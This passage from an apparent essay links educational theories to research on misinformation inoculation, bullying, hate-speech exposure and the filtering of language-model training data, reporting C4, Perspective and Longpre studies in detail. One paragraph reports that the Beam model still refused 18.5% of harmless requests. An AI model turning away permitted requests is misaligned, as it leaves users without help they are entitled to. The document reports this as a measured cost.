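One hostile essay cut the students' agreement almost in half. The supportive arguments prevented about an eighth of that drop, and the refuted counterarguments prevented about three fifths. McGuire compared the process to vaccination. A weak dose of the opposing case shows people that their belief is open to attack, which gives them a reason to prepare a defence, but it doesn't change their minds. In a companion experiment, the protection also worked against arguments that the earlier material had not mentioned, so the students were doing more than repeating the answers they had read.

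Later researchers found smaller effects. Banas and Rains (2010) pooled decades of studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* and found that inoculation outperformed no treatment by 0.43 standard deviations and supportive arguments by 0.22. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and by the usual convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

The results support Locke's account of the young man whose principles collapse in bad company, and they fit Milton's view that bad books are valuable because a reader can refute them. But McGuire chose beliefs that were unusually easy to overturn and measured opinions about health after a few days, so his experiments provide little evidence about character. Inoculation can also protect false beliefs. Doctors later gave up routine annual chest X-rays for healthy people, so McGuire's method made at least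 some of his students better at resisting what turned out to be sound advice.

### Suspicion and discrimination

That weakness matters more when the aim is to teach people to recognize something. Psychologists have adapted inoculation to online misinformation, most visibly in the games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. In *Bad News*, the player builds an audience by publishing fake news, and so learns common techniques such as impersonating an official source or stirring up anger. In early studies, players rated fake items as less reliable after playing than before.

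Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, pointed out that this result has two possible explanations: players may have become better at telling true news from fake, or more suspicious of all news. Suppose that a player reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true ones and four of the false. After the game she believes six of the true ones and two of the false. Her belief in fake news has halved, but she also believes two fewer true headlines, and can tell the two kinds apart no better than before. Lowering the threshold of a toxicity filter has a similar effect, because the filter then removes more abuse but also more harmless pages.

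The two researchers reanalysed five earlier studies with a method from signal detection theory, which measures the ability to tell true items from false ones separately from the general tendency to answer "false". Where the true and false items were comparable, the games had not made players better at telling them apart, only more likely to call any item false. Plato's criminal likewise suspects honest people along with crooks, a fault that Locke's tutor was supposed to correct.

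Defenders of the games replied with new data. Leder and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added exercises in which players judged items and learned whether they were right, and found that this improved discrimination. Simchon and colleagues (2025) then applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments with about 37,000 participants, and concluded that inoculation improves discrimination rather than simply making people more suspicious. Sander van der Linden, who helped develop the games, worked on both papers, so independent replication would be useful, but his involvement is not a reason to dismiss the analysis.

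The dispute is partly about different interventions, since the 33 experiments include videos and written messages as well as games. The finding about feedback seems the most useful here. A player who sees only examples of trickery learns that trickery is common. To tell it from honest reporting, she also needs honest examples and someone to correct her both when she trusts trickery and when she doubts honest reporting.

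### Overprotected children

Research on bullying bears on Locke's warning that a boy who has been "hoodwink'd" becomes easy prey. *Parenting Behavior and the Risk of Becoming a Victim and a Bully/Victim* (Lereya, Samara and Wolke, 2013) combined 70 studies covering more than 200,000 children. It compared the parenting of children who were bullied, or who both bullied others and were bullied, with that of children in neither group.

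Victims of bullying were somewhat more likely than non-victims to have had harsh, neglectful or abusive parents, and also to have had overprotective ones. The two groups differed by 0.10 to 0.31 standard deviations on the various kinds of negative parenting. These differences are small. Even at 0.31, a randomly chosen victim would score higher than a randomly chosen non-victim about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Parental warmth, involvement, support and supervision were associated with less bullying, by similarly small margins.

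Wolke has suggested that overprotection might leave a child without practice in handling conflict. But parents also become protective because their child is being bullied, or because the child was already anxious or frail, and bullies often pick on such children. Most of these studies measured parenting and bullying at about the same time, so they can't show which came first. Overprotection in these studies also differs from keeping a child away from bad language or indecent books, since children whose parents never let them walk to school alone could still hear insults in the playground.

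Lereya and colleagues found that supervision was associated with better outcomes for children and overprotection with worse ones. The children who fared better had parents who knew what was going on and talked to them about it, so the result does not support leaving children to learn from the playground alone. These parents sound more like Locke's tutor than like parents who shield their children from everything or from nothing.

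### Getting used to hatred

Plato's idea that harm builds up through small daily exposure, like grazing in a bad pasture, also has a modern counterpart in research on hate speech. *Exposure to Hate Speech Increases Prejudice Through Desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) reports two nationally representative surveys in Poland, with 1,007 and 682 participants, and an experiment with 76. Desensitization is the weakening of a reaction through repetition, so a person who sees a slur every day may stop finding it shocking, and then think less of the people it is aimed at.

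In the surveys, people who encountered hate speech more often were less sensitive to it, and people who were less sensitive were more prejudiced. These correlations could also arise because prejudiced people seek out places where hate speech is common. In the experiment, people exposed to hateful material rated hate speech as less offensive than a control group did, and showed more prejudice against the people it targets.

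This is direct evidence that raw exposure to hatred can do harm. It also contradicts the idea that exposure is enough to make people recognize hatred, since the participants, if anything, became worse at noticing it. But the evidence is modest. With 76 people in two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and it measured them soon after the exposure, so it doesn't show whether they last. The hateful comments also came without any reply or explanation of their effect on the people they attacked. The experiment did not test what happens when a teacher discusses such comments with a class.

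### Lessons without exposure

Some dangers, such as sexual abuse, are too serious for anyone to propose graded exposure, so schools have had to try teaching children to recognize abuse without exposure. Typical programmes teach children that their bodies belong to them, that some kinds of touching and secrets are wrong, and that they should refuse, leave and tell an adult. Teachers use films, plays, puppets and role-play.

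*School-Based Education Programmes for the Prevention of Child Sexual Abuse* (Walsh et al., 2015), a systematic review published by Cochrane, covers 24 trials with 5,802 participants. Children who took part scored 0.61 standard deviations higher than other children on questionnaires about abuse. The gain was 0.45 when they had to judge short descriptions of situations, which is closer to recognising abuse. Two small trials, with 102 children in total, tested behaviour by having a stranger try to persuade a child to leave with him. The odds that children protected themselves were nearly six times as high after the lessons, but with so few children the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 2 and 16. The lessons did not make the children noticeably more anxious.

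Walsh and colleagues found no trial that measured whether the programmes reduced abuse, and a child who gives the right answer in a classroom may still be unable to resist a trusted relative. Still, the review counts against Milton's claim that people cannot know good without a trial by evil, at least if "trial" means first-hand experience. Children can learn to recognize a danger from a description of it and an explanation of why it is wrong, much as Plato hoped his elderly judge would learn from watching other people.

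This kind of lesson is harder to teach when the subject is language. A teacher can describe abuse without abusing anyone, but to explain why a word is an insult she usually has to quote it, which exposes the class to it. The difference between describing something and exposing the learner to it is even smaller for a model trained only on text.

Of these studies, only McGuire's experiment compared no exposure, raw exposure and explained exposure, and explained exposure gave the best protection against a later attack. The research on feedback and abuse prevention also supports explanation, though in other settings and with other measures. There is much less support for the gradual part of Locke's method. None of these studies compared a gradual sequence of harder examples with the same examples given all at once, or varied the age at which children met them, so they leave Locke and Rousseau's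 disagreement on this point unresolved.

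## What word lists and classifiers removed from web text

A developer can control what a language model reads far more completely than a parent can control what a child reads, and the simplest method is to ban certain words. The best-documented example is C4, a corpus that Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google built from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Longpre and colleagues later filtered C4 by toxicity score.

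### One listed word

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited the web text that a Google team had filtered. To keep only natural English, the team had discarded lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, and pages with fewer than five sentences. It had also discarded every page that contained any word from a public list.

The list is Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the picture agency compiled to keep embarrassing words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Its staff asked, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They conceded that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, and they invited others to add words. The question suits a search box because a user who doesn't see a suggestion can still type the word, much as the Bowdlers' readers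 could look up the full plays. A model trained only on C4 has no other copy of a page that the list removed.

Henrietta Bowdler cut lines from a play and kept the rest, but the C4 filter removed any page that contained a listed word. It would remove all of *The Tempest* if the play were on a single web page, because Miranda, who remembers no woman's face but her own, says "I do not know one of my sex", and "sex" is on the list. It would also remove the bus driver's page if her passenger's insult was on the list. C4 has no visible gap where a deleted page used to be, unlike the copy of Shakespeare that Sankey censored.

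A filter that deletes any page containing a listed word removes long pages more often than short ones. Dodge and colleagues published a version of C4 without the word-list filter, which has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while the standard version has 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, and the average deleted page had roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. If each word independently has a probability *p* of being on the list, a page of *n* words survives with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a page of 400 words survives 96% of the time, a page of 1,400 words 87% of the time, and a novel of 100,000 words almost never. Listed words cluster in real text, so the formula only shows the direction of the effect, and some of the deleted pages may have been long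 for other reasons.

### Whose pages disappeared

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the list had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The remaining 69% of documents were not necessarily harmless, since some could still have contained slurs.

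The researchers then checked whether the filter was more likely to delete pages that mentioned certain identities. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with deletion, ahead of words for race and ethnicity. In a sample of 50 deleted documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including pages on same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the filter was meant to remove. The sample is small, but errors like these could easily leave the corpus with little about gay and lesbian people besides pornography and abuse.

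The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to its most probable variety of English. The list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. The model learned these categories from 60 million tweets and census data on the places they came from, and web pages are written differently from tweets. If the model associated swearing with a dialect, it could have misclassified some profane pages, which would exaggerate the gap.

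Even so, the web snapshot and the other filters did more than the word list to make African American English scarce in C4. Only 0.07% of the remaining documents, about 255,000 pages, were in that category. Without the word list there would have been roughly 440,000, still only about one page in 900.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering with word lists. Like the Perspective classifier, word lists miss politely worded hatred and don't account for who is speaking, though many people find a reclaimed slur less offensive from a Black speaker than from a white one. The researchers expected models trained on a corpus filtered with word lists to do badly on text by and about minorities, but they did not train any to test this.

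### Filtering C4 a second time

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained models on filtered text. They started from C4, which had already been filtered with the word list, and used Perspective API to make three cleaner copies with thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The copies kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The lowest threshold must have removed a great many pages that no reader would object to.

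They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version and ran the standard test of toxic generation, with 100,000 openings from English web pages and 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each. The table gives the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Perspective. The last column covers text the models wrote without an opening.

| Training data and output filter | Toxic openings | Harmless openings | No opening |
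|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| C4 filtered at 0.2 | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| C4 filtered at 0.1 | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| C4 filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| All of C4, with output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| C4 filtered at 0.05, with output filter | 8% | 1% | 1% |

Filtering the training data reduced toxic generation, which fits the argument from imitation. But a model trained on only the cleanest fifth of C4 still continued two in five of the toxic openings with toxic text. An output filter worked better, without removing any training data. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the filter returned the first that a separate classifier scored as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic of the four if none qualified. This only helps while the developer is running the model. Anyone who downloads the parameters can run the model without the filter, but they cannot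 easily undo a choice of training data.

The same Perspective threshold can flag very different shares of the same dataset in different studies. Welbl and colleagues report that only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher, while Longpre and colleagues lost 24% of C4 at a threshold of 0.5. The teams may have split the documents differently before scoring them, or Jigsaw may have changed the classifier between the studies.

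Welbl and colleagues also had at least three people rate each sample of the models' text. The raters agreed with Perspective that the filtered models wrote less abuse. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Past a certain point, a developer who keeps pushing the score down may mainly be teaching the model not to mention gay people.

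### What got worse

All the models trained for the same 300,000 steps, so the filtered ones processed as much text as the others, but from a narrower selection. With the strictest filter, the loss on the least toxic C4 pages rose by 0.17, so the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. On the most toxic pages the loss rose by 0.9, or about 59% less probability. Developers partly want the increase on toxic pages, because a model that predicts abuse badly tends to write less of it, but the increase on the least toxic pages simply makes the model worse. The strictest filter made the model about as good at predicting C4 text as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. A linear probe for toxicity also became slightly less accurate, a possible early sign of the loss of recognition that Longpre and colleagues measured two years later.

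Filtering hurt the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors about equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the sentences about actresses. The unfiltered model had a lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on sentences about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering raised the loss most for Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model was already worse at tweets in African American English than at tweets in White-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

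Welbl and colleagues found evidence against the automatic scores and in favour of filtering when they had language models continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective rated the continuations of the African American English tweets as much more toxic, both before and after filtering. Human raters found hardly any difference between the dialects and judged that filtering had reduced toxicity in both.

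Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern without filtering a corpus. They took GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained, and tried four ways of making it less toxic. One trained the model further on harmless comments, another steered it with a toxicity classifier, a third combined its predictions with those of a smaller model, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

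The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity, such as "gay" or "Muslim". GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and the third method, at a high strength setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

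Crowdworkers found that all four methods produced less toxic text than the original GPT-2. They also found that all four strayed further from the topic when the opening was in African American English. Given the African American English version of a tweet about confronting a rude man, one method continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". Part of the deterioration comes not from bias but from training the methods on news-site comments and testing them on tweets. That mismatch doesn't explain the difference between the dialects, because it applied to both.

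### How a classifier inherits a judgement

Perspective and the classifiers in Xu's experiments learned from comments that people had labelled. Xu and colleagues describe two ways the labels cause these errors. In one, annotators who do not know African American English misjudge ordinary remarks in it as rude, and a classifier trained on their labels repeats the mistake.

A classifier can also learn to score harmless text too high when every label is correct. Suppose a set of forum comments includes 1,000 with the word "gay", and 600 of these are abusive because people who hate gay men post abuse on forums. Of 10,000 other comments, 500 are abusive. A classifier trained on these labels learns that the word "gay" raises the chance of abuse from 5% to 60%. A wedding announcement containing the word then starts with a high score, which the rest of the text has to bring down. Better-informed annotators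 would not help, but adding many harmless comments that mention gay people to the training data would.

Even careful raters disagree. Welbl's raters reached about 0.49 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They also had no instructions about dialect, which Welbl and colleagues defend on the ground that a language model has no identity and so cannot safely use a reclaimed slur as a member of the group could. That is a good argument for judging what a model writes, but it does not justify deleting the same word from a page that a member of the group wrote. A filter that uses one score for both purposes cannot distinguish the two cases.

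### Writing about harm and promoting it

Pages that discuss hatred share much of their vocabulary with pages that promote it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the usual division between safe and toxic text with three labels. A page is safe if it has nothing to do with any of five kinds of harm, topical if it discusses one neutrally or critically, and toxic if it promotes or assists one. For illegal activities, their topical example is IBM's explanation of ethical hacking, in which companies pay people to find weaknesses in their systems, and their toxic example is a guide to buying drugs on the dark web. For hatred and violence, the topical example is an encyclopedia's history of American riots and protests, while the toxic pages promote racial hatred or endorse terrorism.

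By one estimate, toxic pages make up 2.1% to 4.1% of large web corpora, and topical pages, which discuss harm, make up 3.4% to 10.6%. A filter based only on subject would therefore probably delete more discussion of harm than harmful text.

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft tested filters on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. They fed each page to Perspective in pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score. About 80% of the pages Perspective flagged were toxic, but it caught only 51% of the toxic pages. They also gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a detailed prompt with the definitions and some examples. It caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The comparison favours the prompt, because the team had refined it for this task, while Jigsaw never designed Perspective to detect drug guides or conspiracy theories. The same prompt worked much worse with other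 models, one of which caught only 3% of the toxic pages.

The errors clustered on pages that report hatred without endorsing it, such as a news story that repeats what one person said about another. The bus driver's page is one of these. For hatred and violence, the GPT-4o prompt caught 61% of toxic pages, and 27% of the pages it flagged were not toxic.

A large model is too expensive to run on trillions of tokens, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels to train a small classifier called HarmFormer. HarmFormer made mistakes on the same reporting pages, and they attribute some of its errors to the prompt's mislabeling of those pages. Classifiers can evidently learn mistakes from a machine annotator as well as from a human one.

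### How developers filter now

Word lists are still in use. In 2025, Mendu and colleagues named Shutterstock's list and Perspective among the tools that practitioners rely on. But a developer with enough money now uses several filters, most of which are unrelated to toxicity.

Reflection AI describes in detail how it filtered web text for its open-weight model Beam. It started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. It then separated mathematics, code and science from general English. The general English pages held about 101 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates, applying simple rules about form and using a quality classifier reduced these to 6.7 trillion, or about one token in 15. A word list that removed a fifth of the text looks lenient by comparison, though a quality filter probably also deletes a good deal of abuse, since so much abuse is badly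 written.

Reflection separated pages by subject first because a set of standard web filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in the technical pages it had chosen to keep. Rules that suit ordinary prose remove equations and code as junk. The company also tested its quality classifier on a small set of hand-picked pages meant to expose particular mistakes, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. A developer could similarly sort pages by dialect and judge each group by a standard that fits it.

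For safety, the company removed sexual and other "not safe for work" material, along with sensitive personal information such as details that could identify somebody. It also cites safety as a reason for deleting duplicates, because a model is more likely to memorize a passage that appears many times in its training data. For future models, it plans separate filters for individual harms, which other developers have already tried with knowledge about weapons.

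Reflection did much of its safety work on Beam during post-training. In reinforcement learning, a judge model lowered Beam's score both for answering harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones. The C4 word list was used without a similar penalty for deleting harmless pages. In the company's own tests, the finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but still turned away 18.5% of harmless ones.

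## The 2023 experiment that found filtered models worse at recognizing toxicity

Welbl and colleagues had found only weak evidence, from a linear probe, that filtering makes a model worse at recognizing toxicity. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues tested this directly by training 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the training text one at a time. The models with the most heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it, even though every model had been trained on labelled examples before the test.

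### One change at a time

The experiment used two corpora. The first was C4 without the word-list filter that Google had applied to the standard version, so it contained pages that Welbl and colleagues' models were not trained on. This may partly explain why the two teams disagree about how much of C4 scores above 0.5. The second was the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, medical papers, court filings, computer code and web pages.

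The researchers used Perspective to make five filtered copies of each corpus, at thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and made a sixth with the word list. For C4 they also built an inverse filter, which deleted documents with toxicity scores below 0.06. It removed about 8% of the text and slightly raised the proportion of abuse.

Every model trained for 88,064 steps, or about 185 billion tokens, regardless of the size of its corpus. A model with a heavily filtered corpus therefore trained on as many tokens as the others, but more of them were repeated text.

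Before each recognition test, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on labelled statements for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, or 1.28 million examples counting repeats. Models pretrained on filtered text therefore got the same amount of training for the test as models pretrained on unfiltered text.

The score on each test is the percentage chance that a model rates a randomly chosen toxic statement as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that guesses at random scores about 50.

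### What each filter cost

The table gives the results for C4. Its last two columns show the average percentage change from the unfiltered model, over four tests of recognizing toxicity and three of generating it.

| Training data | Text kept | Recognition | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Unfiltered | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7 | 0.0 |
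| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2 | −52.1 |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8 | −25.6 |

Each stricter threshold reduced both abilities, but not in the same proportion. A threshold of 0.5 lowered recognition by 1.8 points and toxic generation by 35. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 lowered recognition by another 3.4 points and toxic generation by only 17, so each point of reduction in toxic generation came with about four times as much lost recognition. On the Pile, too, the last step lost about four times as much recognition per point as the earlier ones. A developer who wanted cleaner output and cared at all about recognition would have little reason to go below 0.5.

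The word list offered a worse tradeoff than the classifier. On C4, it reduced models' ability to recognize toxicity as much as a classifier threshold of 0.5 did, but it reduced toxic generation much less. On the Pile, the two filters had nearly the same effects, but the word list deleted 29% of the text and the classifier only 19%.

The figures for toxic generation combine different kinds of measurement. For 84.6% of toxic openings, the unfiltered model wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. The model with the strictest filter, set at 0.3, did so for 55.0%. For harmless openings, the rate fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. On short prompts about gender, race and religion, the share of toxic continuations fell from 3.9% to 1.2%. As in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, toxic openings could still lead the filtered model to produce toxic text.

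Perspective also scored these continuations, while the labels in the recognition tests came from other sources. The loss of recognition is smaller than the fall in toxic generation, but it doesn't depend on how Perspective scored the results.

### Where the recognition went

The recognition score is the mean of four percentage changes. For the model filtered at 0.3, they were as follows.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered at 0.3 | Change |
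|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames: offensive remarks and implied stereotypes | 91.2 | 89.4 | −2.0% |
| ToxiGen: subtle machine-written remarks about minorities | 91.1 | 90.2 | −1.0% |
| DynaHate, round 3: hate speech written to fool a classifier | 89.0 | 82.1 | −7.8% |
| DynaHate, round 4: the same, after another round of attempts | 84.2 | 75.6 | −10.2% |

The four changes average −5.2%, and the two DynaHate tests contribute about 86% of the total. DynaHate's writers tried to produce hateful statements that a detector would miss, or harmless ones it would flag. Researchers retrained the detector between rounds, so the writers had to keep finding new ways to fool it. On round 4, the unfiltered model put about 16 in 100 pairs of statements in the wrong order, and the filtered model about 24.

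On the other two tests the filtered model was almost as good as the unfiltered one. Labelled examples seem to have taught it most of what it needed to recognize ordinary offensive remarks, but much less of what it needed to recognize deliberate deception. That resembles Locke's worry about the young man who has learned his lessons and then meets people who are good at getting round them. But disguise can't be the whole explanation, because ToxiGen's remarks are also subtle and the filtered model lost only 1% there. Perhaps machine-written remarks have patterns that any model can learn during fine-tuning.

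The figure of 5.2 is also the worst result in the experiment. Filtering the Pile at 0.3 left almost the same share of its text, 60.1%, but the model trained on it lost only 2.7 points, and its score fell by less than 4% on each DynaHate test. The sudden drop between 0.5 and 0.3 on C4 did not recur on the Pile, so it may be partly due to chance in one training run.

The 5.2% drop in recognition and the 52.1% drop in toxic generation aren't directly comparable, because toxic generation can fall by 100%, while recognition can fall by only about 44% before the model is guessing. The average recognition score fell from 88.9 to 84.3, so the strict filter removed about 12% of the model's advantage over guessing. That is a moderate loss for a chatbot and a more serious one for a model that moderates a forum, where people write to fool the detector.

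### Questions that had nothing to do with abuse

Filtering also made the models worse at answering questions on other subjects. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one set of questions and then tested it on about 30 sets, which they grouped by source and type. Filtering C4 at a threshold of 0.95 raised the average score by 0.2%, which is effectively no change. The average fell by 0.7% at a threshold of 0.9, 2.0% at 0.5 and 2.7% at 0.3. At the strictest setting, scores fell by 4.4% on questions from the web and 3.8% on those from Wikipedia, but only 0.3% on academic ones.

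The inverse filter improved the average by 1.7%, although it too removed text. One reason may be that documents with high toxicity scores are often good in other respects. In C4 they were 2.5 times as long as the average document, and in the Pile 3.5 times. The Pile's books contained much more profanity and sex than its other sources, and they also scored well for quality. Bowdler had found the same mixture in *Othello*, and a filter that deletes whole documents cannot remove the toxic text and keep the rest.

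### The quality filter

Filtering for quality did not make the models' output less abusive. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that Google had already applied to the training data of two large models. It compares each page with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, and scores it from 0 (close resemblance) to 1 (no resemblance). In C4, pages rated high and low in quality contained about the same amount of profanity, toxicity and sexual material.

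For the quality filter, the researchers deleted pages that scored above 0.975, 0.95, 0.9 or 0.7. The last setting kept only 45.6% of C4, and the model trained on it recognized toxicity 1.8% better than the unfiltered model but also wrote 9.6% more of it. Question answering improved at every setting, by 2.5% at the mildest and 0.7% at the strictest. The numbers in the appendix show that toxicity recognition improved at three of the four settings and fell by 0.1% at the mildest. The main text also reports a gain, but the caption above those numbers states that quality filtering reduces recognition.

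The increase in toxic generation is hard to explain. More abuse in well-written pages would not explain it, because toxic generation also rose, by 9.7%, when the researchers removed the highest-rated 27% of C4. They conclude that a single quality score cannot account for both results. A developer who filters only for quality may be making a model more abusive, and would have to measure toxic generation to find out.

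### Missing text or missing abuse

Filtering at 0.3 deletes two fifths of C4, and the smaller corpus may explain the losses in question answering. Longpre and colleagues report several other results suggesting that it does not explain those in toxicity recognition.

The best comparison comes from the experiments on the Pile, which also tested removing one source at a time. Removing code and mathematics left 80.9% of the text, and the model's toxicity recognition rose by 0.2%. The toxicity filter at a threshold of 0.5 left 80.7%, and recognition fell by 1.6%. The corpora were nearly the same size, so the difference must come from what the filter removed. The quality filter supports the same conclusion, since it could remove more than half the corpus and still improve recognition.

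A model can easily do without code when recognizing English insults, though, so deleting code isn't quite a fair control. A better control would delete a random fifth of the English prose, but the study had no such model. The other deletions are harder to interpret. Removing books, or a set of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, took out only 7% of the text each time and lowered recognition by 1.3% and 1.5%, respectively. Those sources contain a lot of toxic text, but they are also the most varied writing in the Pile, and models trained without them were also worse at answering ordinary questions. Some of the lost recognition could therefore come from a poorer grasp of English in general.

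The inverse filter is the most striking evidence against shrinkage, because removing text improved recognition on all four tests. It is less clear what the result shows about toxic text. Removing the mildest pages raised the share of C4 scoring above 0.5 only from about 24% to about 26%, which seems unlikely to have increased toxic generation by 15.6% on its own. The pages with the lowest scores may have been poor training material for some other reason, for example because many of them were lists or boilerplate.

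Longpre and colleagues nevertheless recommend inverse filters to developers whose models must identify toxic text. That is reasonable advice for a moderation tool, which only labels other people's comments, so its tendency to write abuse hardly matters. In a chatbot, the extra toxic output would be a real drawback, and whether a developer should accept it depends on how much post-training can remove.

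### Small differences, single runs

Training a model of this size is expensive, and Longpre and colleagues trained only one for each setting, so they could not measure how much two models trained on identical data would differ by chance. Their appendix contains a hint, because it lists the unfiltered C4 model twice with different scores, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters. The two scores are 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames, and 89.0 and 87.4 on the third round of DynaHate. Whatever the reason for these differences, a gap of one or two points on a single test means very little.

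Averages over the four tests are steadier, at 88.9 and 88.8 for the two entries. The ordering of the results is also some evidence that filtering had an effect. If it made no difference to recognition, five models would fall in exact order of strictness about once in 120 tries, but they did so on both C4 and the Pile. It is fairly safe to say that stricter filtering reduced recognition in these models. The size of the loss at any one threshold is much less certain, particularly at the mild settings.

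Developers tend to use mild filters. According to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, its developers removed the 5% of documents in each language that their own classifiers scored as most toxic. The closest filter in the 2023 experiment used a threshold of 0.9, which removed about 5% of C4 and lowered toxicity recognition by 0.9 points. That loss could be real, but few users would notice it.

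These models were also tiny by current standards. Reflection's Beam trained on about 130 times as many tokens. A filter that removes a fixed share of a corpus misses more abusive text when the corpus is larger, so a large filtered model may still train on enough of it to recognize abuse. If so, the deficit should shrink as models grow.

Another part of the same study gives a reason for doubt. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on snapshots of the web from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on news, tweets and other material from known years. For each year between the pretraining text and the test data, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored about 0.4 points lower on average, even after fine-tuning on material from the same period as the test. The 20-million-parameter models scored less than 0.1 points lower. So at least one effect of pretraining data survived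 fine-tuning and was stronger in the larger models. The researchers did not report the same comparison for toxicity.

### Evidence since 2023

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a model of current size. Outsiders would find this difficult because most developers do not publish their filtering scripts, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filtering methods. A developer could do it privately by training a second model on unfiltered text, but would have to pay for a model it didn't intend to release.

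Some smaller experiments suggest the same. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimated which training tokens contributed most to a model's toxic output and suppressed their influence during training. The resulting models wrote much less abuse, and the researchers found no representation of toxicity in their layers. They count this as a success, and it is one for reducing toxic output. A model without any internal representation of toxicity would presumably struggle to recognize it, but the experiment didn't measure this.

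Li, Chen and colleagues ran the closest thing to a replication. They trained models of about a billion parameters, all on the same amount of clean text, so a loss of clean data could not affect the result. Toxicity recognition on ToxiGen still improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts in the corpus rose from zero to a quarter.

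## The 2025 experiment that added 4chan posts to the training data

Longpre and colleagues measured toxic generation in models fresh from pretraining, but few people use a model in that state. Li, Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much toxic text a model writes after its developer has tried to correct it. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they trained a series of models on web text with increasing shares of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan posts wrote more toxic text before correction, but after correction, the models trained on 10% 4chan posts wrote less than those trained on none.

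Other groups had found that post-training bypasses a model's ability to write abuse without removing it, so a little further training can bring the abuse back. This led Li, Chen and colleagues to reason that if developers cannot remove a model's knowledge of toxicity, they might do better to strengthen it, because a well-defined concept should be easier to find and suppress.

### More concepts than dimensions

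A model's activations at any point in its computation are a list of numbers, and a list of 1,024 numbers is a position in a space with 1,024 dimensions. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that a more toxic passage lies further along the toxicity direction. Two directions at right angles are independent, because moving along one doesn't change the position along the other. At smaller angles they overlap, and the cosine of the angle measures how much, from 0 at a right angle to 1 when the directions are the same.

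A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a language model presumably needs to represent many more concepts than that. The directions for some concepts must therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives an example with three independent concepts in two dimensions, where changing one inevitably affects others.

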